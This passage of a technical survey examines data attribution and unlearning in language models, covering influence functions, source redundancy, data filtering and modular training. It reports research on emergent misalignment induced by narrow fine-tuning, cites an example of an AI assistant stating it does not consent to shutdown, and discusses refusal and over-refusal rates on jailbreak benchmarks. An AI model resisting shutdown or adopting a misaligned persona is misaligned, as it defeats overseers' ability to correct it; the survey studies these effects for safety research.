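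Both uses need a model that has already had at least some of the fine-tuning, so they detect spillover but do not predict it from the text. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) partly addresses this limitation by finding the persona directions before any misaligned model exists and testing them with interventions and matched random controls.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) repeated the analysis on four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. It compared each misaligned model with one fine-tuned on good advice in the same subject, which cancels features that rise only because the text is medical or legal. In the largest Gemma model, adding a single feature produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, against at most 35% after fine-tuning. About a fifth of the candidate features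 produced misaligned answers when added, while features chosen at random from the same list almost never did. In the three models tested, the average rate was 0.2% or less for random features and 2.2 to 4.6% for the selected ones.

The persona account does not explain everything. In Qwen and one of the Gemma models, Vetter and colleagues found that subtracting the features that were best at causing misbehaviour did not remove it from the fine-tuned models. A feature may be able to produce bad behaviour even if fine-tuning did not act through it. Fine-tuning also weakened features for refusals and for the assistant's own identity, and strengthening them again reduced misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports a similar effect.

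*BLOCK-EM* (2026) keeps a set of features from becoming more active while the model learns the narrow task, and reports up to 95% less emergent misalignment. This supports the view that the spread of misalignment depends on those features.

*Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry* (2026) comes closest to testing corpus overlap, because it uses features to compare training text with behaviour. In five models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, features associated with datasets that cause misalignment were closer to features for harmful behaviour than features associated with harmless datasets were. Removing the training examples nearest to the harmful features reduced misalignment by 34.5%, considerably more than removing examples at random. The measure therefore identified some of the responsible text in advance.

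Vetter and colleagues found a limit to this approach. They ranked a million web documents by how strongly each activated the persona features, and the top results were stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. Two texts can therefore activate the same features and still have very different effects when a model trains on them, perhaps because one has the form of an assistant's answer.

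### What a list of features can miss

Any overlap score leaves out the error term $\varepsilon(h)$, so it misses anything two sources share that the autoencoder didn't capture. The error can also affect an edit. When Zehavi and colleagues replaced the model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model got worse on retained facts and general text, even with no features removed. They avoided this by subtracting the selected features from the original activation. An ordinary autoencoder can also inflate the score by mixing small details into broad features, which makes two authors look alike even when the model distinguishes them.

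The score also depends on the autoencoder's size. In a larger autoencoder, a feature may split into several narrower ones, or a more specific feature may absorb part of what it used to cover. In the invented example, the earthquake feature might split into one for Japanese earthquakes, which fires on 38% of target passages and 1% of others, and one for foreign earthquakes, which fires on 2% of target passages and 9% of others. If activation strength stays the same, the overlap falls from 0.32 to 0.24, even though the model has not changed.

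*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) points out that researchers can match features by their directions, by when they fire, by their effects on the output or by their descriptions, and that these methods can give different results. Duan's predictions for Llama still held when the number of features rose from 32,000 to 128,000, but they became less reliable for choosing clean features. A developer who relies on an overlap score should at least compute it with autoencoders of several sizes.

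The larger problem is that firing and causing are different things. Muhamed and colleagues derive a formula for the average change in the model's output when a developer sets feature $j$ to zero on data $D$, under simplifying assumptions:

$$\text{Influence}_D(j)=\frac{\lVert u_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}_D[f_j(h)^2]$$

A developer can measure the average squared activation on the text, but not the vector $u_j$, which describes how the output responds to the feature. The term $\sigma^2$ is a constant for the noise in the output. If $u_j$ is the same everywhere, it cancels when a developer compares one feature on two corpora. But an overlap score adds up different features, so it counts a feature that hardly affects the output the same as one that controls it. In practice, Vetter and colleagues found no correlation between how much a feature's activation had risen after fine-tuning and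 how strongly the feature could induce misbehaviour.

Most edits also change weights and affect features only indirectly. Their spillover from one passage to another depends partly on whether the two need similar corrections to the output, which shared features can't show because features describe only the activations. Two passages about earthquakes might share every feature at some layer but need opposite corrections. Raising the model's loss on one would then, at that layer, lower it on the other.

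## Can influence analysis show which sources a behaviour depends on?

Shared features show that a model processes two texts in similar ways, but not whether training on either text made any difference. Influence analysis estimates how a model's output would change if some of its training data had counted for more or had been missing. The estimates are fairly good at finding training text related to a behaviour, but much worse at predicting what happens when a developer deletes that text. When sources overlap, a fact that two of them support can also seem to depend on neither.

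### Deriving the influence function

Training looks for the parameters that minimise the average loss over $N$ examples. Suppose a developer gives one example $z$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$:

$$\hat\theta(\epsilon)=\arg\min_\theta\left[\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}L(z_j,\theta)+\epsilon\,L(z,\theta)\right]$$

The gradient is zero at a minimum, so for every value of $\epsilon$

$$\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\nabla L(z_j,\hat\theta(\epsilon))+\epsilon\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta(\epsilon))=0$$

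Differentiating this with respect to $\epsilon$ and then setting $\epsilon=0$ gives

$$H\,\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\epsilon}+\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)=0$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The parameters therefore move by $-H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$ per unit of extra weight. To find the effect on some measure $f$ of the model's behaviour, such as its loss on a test question, multiply by the gradient of $f$:

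$$\mathcal I_f(z)=-\nabla f(\hat\theta)^{T}H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

The influence function $\mathcal I_f(z)$, which Koh and Liang brought from statistics into deep learning in 2017, is the rate at which a quantity $f$ changes as the weight on training example $z$ changes by a small amount $\epsilon$. Each of the $N$ examples has a weight of $1/N$ in the average training loss, so removing $z$ means setting $\epsilon=-1/N$, and the predicted change in $f$ is $-\mathcal I_f(z)/N$. This estimates cross-influence without retraining.

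Without the Hessian, the formula would be the inner product of two gradients, which determines how much a small gradient-ascent step on one text changes the loss on another. The Hessian accounts for the rest of the training data. Suppose a model has two parameters, the loss has curvature 10 in the first and 0.1 in the second, and both gradients are $(1,1)$. The inner product is 2, half from each parameter. With the inverse Hessian, the result is $0.1+10=10.1$, nearly all from the second parameter. Many other texts constrain the first parameter, so adding or removing one example hardly moves it.

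In the same example, removing $z$ by retraining would move the second parameter 100 times as far as the first, whereas editing the model with a step of gradient ascent on $z$ moves both equally. Compared with retraining, gradient ascent changes the parameter that other texts rely on too much, which may partly explain why it causes so much spillover.

### Approximations for language models

The Hessian of a model with seven billion parameters has 49 quintillion entries, which makes it too large to compute or invert. Most recent work approximates it with EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which treats each layer separately. Within a layer, a token's gradient is the outer product of an activation and an error. EK-FAC therefore describes the layer's curvature with two smaller matrices, one for how the activations vary together and one for how the errors do.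 It then corrects the scale along each combined direction. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this replaces a matrix of 281 trillion entries with two of 17 million each.

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) used EK-FAC on language models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest model in earlier work was an image model with 300 million parameters. Grosse and colleagues had to compute a gradient for every candidate training passage, so they used each gradient for dozens of questions at a time. In some searches they first discarded passages that shared few distinctive words with the question. This filter can miss a source that supports the answer in different words.

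They also left out the attention layers. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) tested this shortcut on a tiny model with about 1.6 million parameters in the layers it analysed. Leaving out attention lowered the accuracy score of the estimates from 0.612 to 0.523 and cut the time needed to score pairs of texts from 3.6 to 2.6 seconds. The paper concludes that attention accounts for only 14.5% of the total influence, but 14.5% is also the proportional drop in the accuracy score, which is not a measure of attention's share of influence.

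The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum and that the parameters respond smoothly to reweighting. Neither is true of large neural networks, and Grosse and colleagues accept that influence functions match real retraining poorly. They interpret the scores more narrowly, as describing where the parameters would settle if a training example gained weight while the model stayed close to its current parameters and predictions. They did not test how well this reflects the training effects they wanted to understand.

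The best-known example in "Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" is a conversation in which an AI assistant says that it does not consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential passages shared short strings with the conversation, such as "continue" and "existing", but had little to do with its meaning. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential passage came from a novel in which the computer Hal asks its crew to stay, and another described a man close to death in the desert. If larger models generalise more abstractly, searching for matching text will miss more of the training data that supports their behaviour.

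Influence was also spread over many passages. A few had very high scores, but no small group accounted for most of the total, which suggests that typical behaviour does not come from memorising a few documents. The influence of a passage fell to nearly zero when its key phrases appeared in the opposite order from the question, so two sources that state the same fact in opposite orders could get very different scores for the same question.

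### From documents to sources

Adding up the scores of all the documents in a source gives an estimate for the whole source. If $f$ is the loss on a text $q$ from corpus $B$, the predicted rise in the total loss on $B$ after removing source $A$ is

$$K_{AB}=\frac1N\sum_{z\in A}\sum_{q\in B}\nabla L(q)^{T}H^{-1}\nabla L(z)=\frac1N\,G_B^{T}H^{-1}G_A$$

where $G_A$ is the sum of the gradients of all the documents in $A$. A developer therefore needs only one summed gradient per source to fill in a table of how much each source supports the model's behaviour on every other. The numbers below are invented, for a model trained on three sources of equal size.

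| Source removed | Change in loss on newspaper | Change in loss on Wikipedia | Change in loss on recipes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper | +3 | +2 | −5 |
| Wikipedia | +2 | +4 | −6 |
| Recipe site | −5 | −6 | +11 |

Removing the newspaper should make the model worse on Wikipedia, which covers some of the same events, and better on recipes. Each column adds up to zero because giving every document the same extra weight would not move the minimum, so the entries measure support relative to the rest of the training data. A negative number means only that the two sources pull the parameters in different directions. It doesn't measure the quality of either source. Real language models stop training before reaching a minimum, so their columns would add up to zero only roughly.

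The table is also symmetric, since the formula predicts that the newspaper supports Wikipedia exactly as much as Wikipedia supports the newspaper. There is some evidence against this symmetry in language models. Matelsky, Ungar and Kording (2024), in *Empirical influence functions to understand the logic of fine-tuning*, fine-tuned a model on one example at a time and recorded how its loss changed on every other example. The results were roughly symmetric for a small image classifier but not for Phi-3, a 3.8-billion-parameter language model. The asymmetry did not follow the logic of the sentences. After Phi-3 learned that an invented thing A is a B and that every B has a C, the probability of the statement that A has a C barely changed. This is only indirect evidence about removing a source from the original training data, which is a different operation from fine-tuning on one sentence.

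*Capability Provenance in Language Models* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study to group influence by kind of text. It examines OLMo3-7B, whose training corpus is public. The researchers sorted the corpus into 576 groups, one for each combination of 24 topics and 24 formats, such as "literature" with "customer support". They sampled up to 10,000 documents from each group, 5.7 million in all, and estimated each document's influence on four multiple-choice tests. They averaged the scores within each group because individual scores were too noisy to interpret.

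Three of the tests, covering science reasoning, science knowledge and social science knowledge, drew on similar groups. Correlations between their profiles across the 576 groups were 0.76 to 0.86, although a figure caption in the paper gives the lower end as 0.53. The fourth test, SocialIQA, which asks about everyday social situations, had a profile that correlated at only 0.06 to 0.22 with the others. Its strongest supporting group was literature in the customer support format, which scored 16 standard deviations above the average for SocialIQA but had negative scores for the other three tests.

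Matlin and colleagues used unlearning to check the scores. For each topic, they made the model forget either the highest-scoring documents or random ones, and compared the loss of accuracy.

| Test | Extra loss from forgetting high-scoring documents (median, percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 1.60 | 1.3 to 2.2 |
| Science knowledge | 0.20 | −0.03 to 0.55 |
| Social science knowledge | 0.17 | −0.18 to 0.42 |
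| Science reasoning | −0.26 | −0.43 to −0.09 |

The scores identified text that mattered for one of four tests, and they did slightly worse than chance for science reasoning. Unlearning is also a doubtful check, because it damages the model's performance on related text in ways that retraining would not.

An average per document does not show how much a whole group matters. The largest group in the corpus has more than 100,000 times as much text as the smallest, so a huge group with a low average could contribute more than a tiny group with a high one. The table also covers only one training corpus. When Matlin and colleagues repeated the analysis on two models trained on other open corpora, forgetting influential documents again caused selective damage, but the map of which groups mattered was different. Producing such a map also takes a lot of computation. The original study used about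 37,000 GPU-hours and scored less than half a per cent of the corpus's documents.

### When each source seems dispensable

Suppose that sources A and B both report the magnitude of an earthquake, and a developer can afford to train four models.

| Training data | Correct answers on the magnitude |
|---|---|
| A and B | 95% |
| A only | 93% |
| B only | 93% |
| Neither | 5% |

Removing either source alone lowers the score by 2 points. Adding these effects predicts a 4-point drop when both are removed, but the actual drop is 90 points. The other 86 points can't be attributed to either source alone, because they are lost only when both are removed.

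This is a property of the data and would appear even in perfect measurements of single removals. Influence functions have the same limitation because they take their gradients from a model that already assigns the answer a high probability. For a one-word answer, the gradient is proportional to the model's error, which is one minus the probability of the right word. If that probability is 0.95 in both the training passage and the question, the product of the two errors is 0.0025. In a model trained on nothing about the earthquake, with a probability of 0.05, the product would be 0.90. The same passage would then have about 360 times as much influence if nothing else changed.

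For source removal, A's small influence score is correct. If the owner of A wants its article gone, the edited model should lose 2 points on the magnitude, as the retrained model does. But the influence score measures only the effect of a correct removal, not the error that an actual edit would add. An edit that suppresses the magnitude itself could cause a 90-point loss, however low A's influence score is. In the DUSK experiments, for example, gradient ascent roughly halved the score on shared facts that retraining left almost unchanged. A low influence score between two sources therefore does not mean that an edit to one will leave the other unaffected.

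The influence estimates for A and B are misleading for subject removal, because a developer who removed the sources with the highest influence would leave both in place. The estimates also go out of date. Once A is gone, removing B lowers the score by 88 points, an effect that a table made before A's removal would badly underestimate.

Splitting the credit does not solve the problem. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, averages what a source adds over every order in which the sources could be added. A adds 88 points if it comes first and 2 if it comes second, so it gets 45, and so does B. These shares add up to 90, but removing either source alone lowers the total by 2 points, not 45.

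Measuring groups in combination is the obvious remedy, but the number of combinations grows quickly. The 576 groups in OLMo's corpus form 165,600 pairs, and measuring every pair would still not be enough for a fact found in five sources, since removing any two would leave three.

Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a correction that needs no retraining. Let $u_S$ be the sum of $H^{-1}\nabla L(z)$ over a group $S$, and let $H_f$ be the Hessian of the measure $f$. The predicted effect of removing the group is

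$$\frac1N\nabla f^{T}u_S+\frac1{2N^2}\,u_S^{T}H_f\,u_S$$

The first term is the usual sum of separate influences. The second adds up an interaction for every pair of examples, and a pair's interaction is large when both examples would shift the model in ways that change $f$ similarly. Doubling a group of near-duplicates doubles the first term and quadruples the second. For a simple yes-or-no classifier, Heo and colleagues show that two similar examples are redundant if their labels agree and complementary if their labels differ. By analogy, two reports would be redundant if they gave the same magnitude, but not if they gave different ones.

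The ordinary sum and the corrected version were both compared with actual retraining on six pairs of small models and datasets, using groups of examples chosen to be similar. The ordinary sum's correlation with the true effect ranged from strong to almost zero. The corrected version correlated better in all six cases, by up to 0.67. This supports the view that redundancy makes the ordinary sum fail, at least in small models. The correction is still limited because it too relies on derivatives taken from the model trained on all the data. These derivatives describe small shifts in the parameters, and removing the last source of a fact is unlikely to cause only a small shift.

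Redundancy also affects the choice of training data. Heo and colleagues used influence to choose 5% of about 270,000 instruction examples, trained Llama-3.1-8B on them, and tested it on seven tasks. The average score was 57.3 with ordinary influence, 63.0 with random selection, and 66.9 with the correction. Ordinary influence did worse than random selection on six of the seven tasks, including school mathematics, where it scored 19.4 and random selection scored 46.8. They attribute this to the highest-scoring examples tending to resemble each other, so that the model learns less from them together than their scores suggest.

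### Influence as a guide for unlearning

Influence functions can also be used to edit a model. Removing the forget set should move the parameters by about $\frac1N H^{-1}\sum\nabla L(z)$, so a developer can add that vector to them in one step. *Recommendation Unlearning via Influence Function* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) applies this method to recommender systems, which predict what a user will want from past clicks. Some of these systems represent each user by combining the items that the user has clicked on, so deleting one click changes the calculation for the user's other clicks even before any parameter changes.

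Zhang and colleagues estimate two effects of deleting clicks from a recommender system's training data. Direct influence comes from the deleted clicks' own terms in the training loss, and "spillover influence" comes from changes in the calculations for the remaining data. Their method, which includes both effects, ran more than 250 times as fast as retraining and gave recommendations of comparable quality. A correct removal includes the spillover, because retraining without the deleted clicks would change those calculations in the same way. Language models do not normally look up other training documents when they process a passage, so the spillover term has no direct counterpart there, and overlapping text affects them only through the shared parameters.

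Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute-to-Delete*, use attribution to set the target of an edit. Gradient ascent should stop when the loss on a forgotten example reaches its value under a retrained model, but that value differs between examples and is unknown without retraining. Datamodel Matching predicts the retrained model's outputs, then fine-tunes the original model to reproduce them on both forgotten and retained examples.

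The predictions come from datamodels, simple formulas that estimate a model's output from the list of examples in its training set. To build one, researchers train many models on random subsets of the data and fit a weight to each example by regression. The predicted output for any training set is a fitted constant plus the weights of its examples. Methods related to influence functions can estimate the weights with less computation.

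Georgiev and colleagues tested this on image classifiers by comparing the edited models' outputs with those of retrained models on forgotten, retained and new images. Their method came closer to retraining than earlier methods and used a small fraction of the computing power that retraining needs. Fine-tuning on predicted outputs worked nearly as well as fine-tuning on a retrained model's real outputs. This approach suits overlapping sources better than gradient ascent because the target for a shared fact would be the retrained model's answer, which is usually correct.

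The result still depends on the predictions, and redundancy can make those inaccurate too. If a developer fitted a linear datamodel to the four earthquake models, the constant would be 26.5% and A and B would each get a weight of 45 points. Without A, the formula would predict 26.5 + 45 = 71.5% accuracy, but the true figure is 93%. Fine-tuning towards that prediction would lower accuracy on a shared fact by about 21 points too much. Redundancy this strong may be rare among individual images in a large dataset, but it should be common when a developer removes a whole newspaper whose stories appear elsewhere.

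In later work, Dolgova and Stich pursue the same aim without influence estimates by training a small network on the retained examples nearest the forget set. The network does not add up separate weights, so it could in principle handle redundancy better if the nearby examples include the other accounts of the same fact.

### Do the scores predict the effect of deletion?

The most direct test of an influence estimate is to delete the highest-scoring documents and retrain. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) discusses a 2025 test in which Coalson and co-authors traced toxic language in a 160-million-parameter model to its training text. Deleting the top 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Deleting half reduced it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. The whole-document scores had mixed toxic passages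 with common function words and stray tokens in harmless text. Penalising about 2% of tokens during training reduced toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10 in models of up to a billion parameters. A source is a much coarser unit than a document, so its total score could hide even more of these differences.

The same paper reports that, in work on tracing facts, the text with the most influence on a factual answer often does not state the fact. The model may instead learn from it which kinds of answer go with a question, or which names are common. Such text supports the answer, but a publisher who wants credit for a fact, or wants it removed, would be looking for text that states it.

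Other studies had found that deleting or upweighting influential examples in language models often had little more effect than doing the same to random ones. In response, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, asked whether influence functions choose the wrong examples or whether changing an example's weight is a poor way to use the right ones. They studied how often four models of one to seven billion parameters declined to answer questions with no known answer. They ranked the fine-tuning examples by influence on this behaviour, took the top and bottom 2.5%, and retrained each model from the same starting point, with the data in the same order.

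Deleting the selected examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes opposite to those predicted. Other weights did not help. Luo and colleagues then kept the selected questions but rewrote the answers to either decline or give a definite reply. This changed the model's behaviour in the intended direction, and by much more than rewriting random examples did.

The experiment was repeated with refusals of harmful requests on the seven-billion-parameter model. The table shows scores on two safety tests, WildJailbreak and HarmBench, where higher means safer. The selected examples are those the influence function ranked as most helpful for refusal. Without any intervention, the model scored 0.792 on WildJailbreak and 0.841 on HarmBench.

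| Change to the examples | Selected by influence | Selected at random |
|---|---|---|
| Double their weight | 0.779 / 0.816 | 0.793 / 0.853 |
| Delete them | 0.784 / 0.825 | 0.763 / 0.806 |
| Rewrite the answers as refusals | 0.880 / 0.859 | 0.795 / 0.844 |
| Rewrite the answers to comply | 0.334 / 0.416 | 0.346 / 0.631 |

Doubling the weight of the "helpful" examples lowered both scores, though it should have raised them. Deleting these examples did less harm than deleting random ones. Rewriting them as refusals helped more than rewriting random examples, but on WildJailbreak, rewriting answers to comply did almost the same damage whichever examples were used. However, the refusal rewrites worsened the score on XSTest, which checks for refusals of harmless requests, from 0.516 to 0.252.

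Rewriting works partly because it introduces new training signals, so its success shows only that the ranking finds examples relevant to the behaviour. Determining what a source contributed requires knowing the effect of deleting it, and the ranking failed the deletion test. This could be due to redundancy, since the other 97.5% of the data may train the model to refuse just as well, or to errors in the approximations. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

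Matlin and colleagues argue that removing a document, changing its weight and replacing it with other text are separate interventions, and that an influence estimate for one is not evidence about the others. They also point out that the value of data changes during training. A document that helped a model acquire an ability may look useless at the end of training, once other text supports the same ability, so scores from the final model can miss its contribution.

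They propose checking a failed prediction by retraining small models, which would show whether the approximation was wrong or the idea behind it was. For overlapping sources, small models could be trained without A, without B and without both. This would reveal a gap like the 86-point one in the earthquake example, although a small model may not rely on the same sources as a large one.

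## Does keeping sources apart during training keep later edits local?

Instead of estimating each source's influence after training, a developer can plan for removal by training the model so that a source's contribution stays in a known set of weights or never enters the model. Experiments show that such a model can lose one source's unique facts while keeping the facts that other sources also state, which ordinary unlearning mostly fails to do. This is the right result for removing a source, but it leaves much of the source's subject in place, so the same methods can fail at removing a subject.

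Researchers have tried four designs: filtering text out before training, training a separate module for each source, sending the updates from labelled text to reserved weights, and giving each source its own neurons alongside a shared set.

### Filtering text before training

If a filter removes exactly one source's documents before training, the resulting model is the retrained reference, so its behaviour on other text is correct by definition. But the developer must choose what to remove in advance, and every later request needs a new training run. Most research on filtering therefore concerns subjects that developers already want to exclude, such as dangerous biology.

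O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, used a language model to list key terms from 24,453 documents in WMDP's biology forget set. They then dropped every training document that contained at least two of the terms, which removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents. Their filtered 6.9-billion-parameter models trained on as many tokens as the unfiltered one and did about as well on tests of general knowledge and common sense. On hazardous biology questions, the filtered models scored near chance when the researchers tested each possible answer separately. When the models saw all the options together, filtering worked less well than circuit breaking, a method applied after training that scrambles a model's activations on harmful text.

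Filtering whole documents is imprecise, because a harmless article may contain a few medical sentences. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, compared deleting whole medical documents with hiding only the medical tokens. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web text. For the largest models, they calculated that an unfiltered model could match the document-filtered model's loss on medical papers with about a thirtieth of the computation, and the token-filtered model's loss with less than a seven-thousandth. In a separate comparison at 521 million parameters, token filtering did less harm to performance on biology for the same loss on medical text.

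### What filtered models still learn

Some of the target text always escapes a filter, and small amounts can matter. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2 picked up basic French from the small amount quoted in English documents. They randomly switched some of their classifier's labels and found that, when labels were nearly accurate, even a small rise in the error rate made filtering much less effective. Their best classifier still had an 11% error rate, measured against labels produced with a sparse autoencoder. A developer can compensate by filtering more aggressively, but this also makes the model worse at everything else.

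The token-filtered models learned little about medicine, but they still learned roughly which text is medical. They scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and one described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria". Yet a simple classifier trained on their activations could separate medical tokens from other tokens almost as well as one trained on the unfiltered model's activations. The filtered models were much worse at separating neurology from infectious disease.

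Models trained on filtered data can also still use information in a prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers in the forget set, and filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the abstract. Similarly, a model trained without a newspaper article could still report its contents if a search tool retrieved it.

How fast a filtered model relearns a subject is another measure of what it kept. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed documents from a web corpus, starting with the most medical, until they had cut 20% of its tokens. They trained models of 113 million to 1 billion parameters on the rest, then fine-tuned them on PubMed, a collection of biomedical papers. The filtered models needed only 100,000 to 130,000 tokens of fine-tuning to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model, compared with about 20 billion tokens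 of earlier training for the largest model. Some of this gain probably came from learning the style of the papers. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of biology text, but they were scored on correct answers to hazardous questions, which require specific facts.

Glarou and Jaggi made relearning harder by adding one step of gradient ascent on medical text after every 50 ordinary training steps. The largest model then needed 2.09 million tokens to catch up. Compared with the unfiltered model, its loss was 4.09 higher on medical questions, 0.59 higher on biology questions and 0.16 higher on general ones. Filtering alone raised these losses by 1.27, 0.44 and 0.03. Gradient ascent can be fairly selective when ordinary training continues around it, but some spillover into other subjects remains.

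### A module for each source

A developer can train a separate module on a source and delete the module on request, instead of excluding the source from training. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) designed such a model, *FlexOlmo*, for organisations that cannot share their data. They first trained a public model with 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of web text. They then froze it and made seven copies of its feedforward layers, which process each token separately. They trained each copy on its own dataset alone, such as news, computer code or Reddit posts. Finally, they combined the copies, called experts, with the public model in one network.

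A router determines how much each expert contributes to a token. If $x$ is the token's activation vector, $M_i$ is expert $i$ and $r_i$ is a vector that represents its dataset, the output is essentially

$$y=\sum_{i\in\text{top }k}\text{softmax}(r_i\cdot x)\,M_i(x)$$

The sum covers the $k$ experts with the highest scores, and the final model used four of eight. To remove a source, the developer deletes $M_i$ and $r_i$. No other weights have trained on its text, so the removal is complete. An optional step after the merge weakens this guarantee slightly. It adjusts all the router vectors together on public text, so the vectors that remain after a deletion would have been adjusted with the deleted expert present.

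When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news and changed little on unrelated tasks. But most of the ability to write news did not depend on that expert. The public model, trained on a corpus with the news articles taken out, still scored 76.0 for news writing, compared with 77.7 for the news expert alone and 80.7 for the complete model.

The researchers also tested whether the models would recite documents from the mathematics dataset. They gave each model the first 32 tokens of 10,000 documents and counted a document as extracted if any of ten continuations closely matched the original. The extraction rate was 1.6% for the mathematics expert alone, 0.7% for the merged model that contained it, and 0.1% for the public model, which had not trained on that dataset. The public model's matches apparently occurred because some openings have only one likely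 continuation, so a test for leftover text would find a few matches even after a perfect removal.

Separate training can lower performance. A version trained separately on four datasets averaged 47.8 across 24 tasks, while a comparable model trained on all the data together averaged 51.5. But the joint model used twice as much computation, and it scored 46.3 when limited to the same computation as the separate version and half the data. A larger problem is that each source needs its own expert. The final model had 37 billion parameters for eight datasets, so this design cannot handle millions of separate articles.

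### Sending updates to reserved weights

*Gradient Routing* (2024) describes a way to separate knowledge within one network. During training, the developer multiplies the gradients from each passage by a mask that depends on the passage's label. A 1 in the mask lets the update reach a part of the network and a 0 blocks it, so the label determines which weights learn from the passage.

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a version called selective gradient masking, meant for subjects that a developer cannot label completely. O'Brien and colleagues' classifier, for example, has to flag more harmless documents than hazardous ones to catch 98% of the hazardous ones. Wybitul and colleagues used selective gradient masking to vary entanglement in the experiments described earlier.

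Before training, the developer reserves a few attention heads and feedforward neurons in every layer for the target subject. Training then treats three kinds of text differently:

| Text | Weights used for the prediction | Weights that learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the target | All | Reserved weights only |
| Labelled as other text | All except the reserved weights | All except the reserved weights |
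| Unlabelled | All | All |

Training on text labelled "other" teaches the model to work without the reserved weights. After training, the developer sets those weights to zero, which removes the knowledge stored in them.

Unlabelled text about the target could put the same knowledge into the ordinary weights. Shilov and colleagues expected this to happen less than in normal training, because once the reserved weights have begun to specialise in the target, a new passage about it should draw on them and mainly update them, even without a label. This effect is called absorption. They measured the updates in a trained model and found that target text did update the reserved weights much more strongly than other text did. But both kinds of text updated the ordinary weights by similar amounts, so update size alone does not explain why so little knowledge leaked.

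To measure leakage, the researchers trained a model with 64 million parameters on simple children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target. They left some Spanish stories unlabelled and recorded the model's Spanish loss after removal. They then determined how much Spanish text an ordinary model needs to reach the same loss:

$$\text{leakage}=\frac{\text{Spanish tokens that give an ordinary model the same loss}}{\text{unlabelled Spanish tokens in training}}$$

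When a fifth of the Spanish text was unlabelled, the model trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens but did only as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000, so the leakage was about 0.007. Leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 when up to 40% of the Spanish text had no label, and was lower in larger models. Filtering has a leakage of 1 by this definition, since a filtered model learns normally from whatever the filter misses.

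These figures probably understate the leakage in realistic cases. English and Spanish use mostly different words, so the network can separate them more easily than two newspapers' accounts of the same earthquake. Shilov and colleagues also calculated leakage without a correction they applied to their other results. Without it, a model can appear to have lost more knowledge than it has, because removing weights can make the right words extremely improbable even if the model retains some of the knowledge.

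In a more realistic test, they trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and removed biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. They compared this with a weak filter, which deleted only the articles labelled as biology, and a strict one, which also deleted articles on medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The table shows how much less computation an ordinary model would need to match each result. A negative number means it would need more.

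| Test text | Weak filter | Strict filter | Gradient masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95% | 96% | 99% |
| Medicine, chemistry and environment | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| Other subjects | −10% | −15% | 5% |

The filtered models improved on other subjects because they spent the same total computation on less varied text.

Whether gradient masking's 38% loss on neighbouring subjects is acceptable depends on the aim. If the aim is to remove the biology articles as a source, the weak filter is the correct comparison. It lost only 7% on those subjects, so most of the damage from gradient masking is unintended. If the aim is to remove biology as a subject, some of the loss on medical articles is intended, because they also contain biology. Gradient masking removed slightly more biology than the strict filter did and kept much more of the neighbouring subjects.

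The separation also weakened the model before the reserved weights were removed, making it as poor at biology as an ordinary model given 85% less computation. Less strict masking reduced this penalty to 30%, and removing the weights afterwards still raised it to 88%. Stricter separation thus gives a cleaner removal but a worse model until then.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues tested a related design in models of up to 5 billion parameters (*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, 2026). They added a small module to every layer for each restricted domain. In an 800-million-parameter model, the domains were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Deleting a domain's module gave about the same results as training without that domain's text. When some of the domain text had no label, deleting the module removed far more of the model's ability in that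 domain than filtering the training data did.

The shared weights in this design also learn from the restricted text. In the 800-million-parameter model, each batch from a restricted domain had a 50% chance of updating them. This helps the model perform well while the module is active, but deleting the module does not remove everything the model learned from the text. The method approximates the behaviour of a model trained on filtered data, which may be enough for a safety team, but it does not give a publisher a guarantee like the one in FlexOlmo.

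Roland and colleagues also show how much a model can learn about a topic from other text. They trained a small model on children's stories, leaving out every story in the category "A Deadline or Time Limit". The model still predicted such stories as well as an ordinary model did after 65% of its training. A model trained with their own method, with the topic's module deleted, matched the ordinary model at 61% of its training. Stories about deadlines presumably share most of their vocabulary and plots with other stories, so neither method could remove much more than what is distinctive about the topic.

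### A shared backbone and a sink for each source

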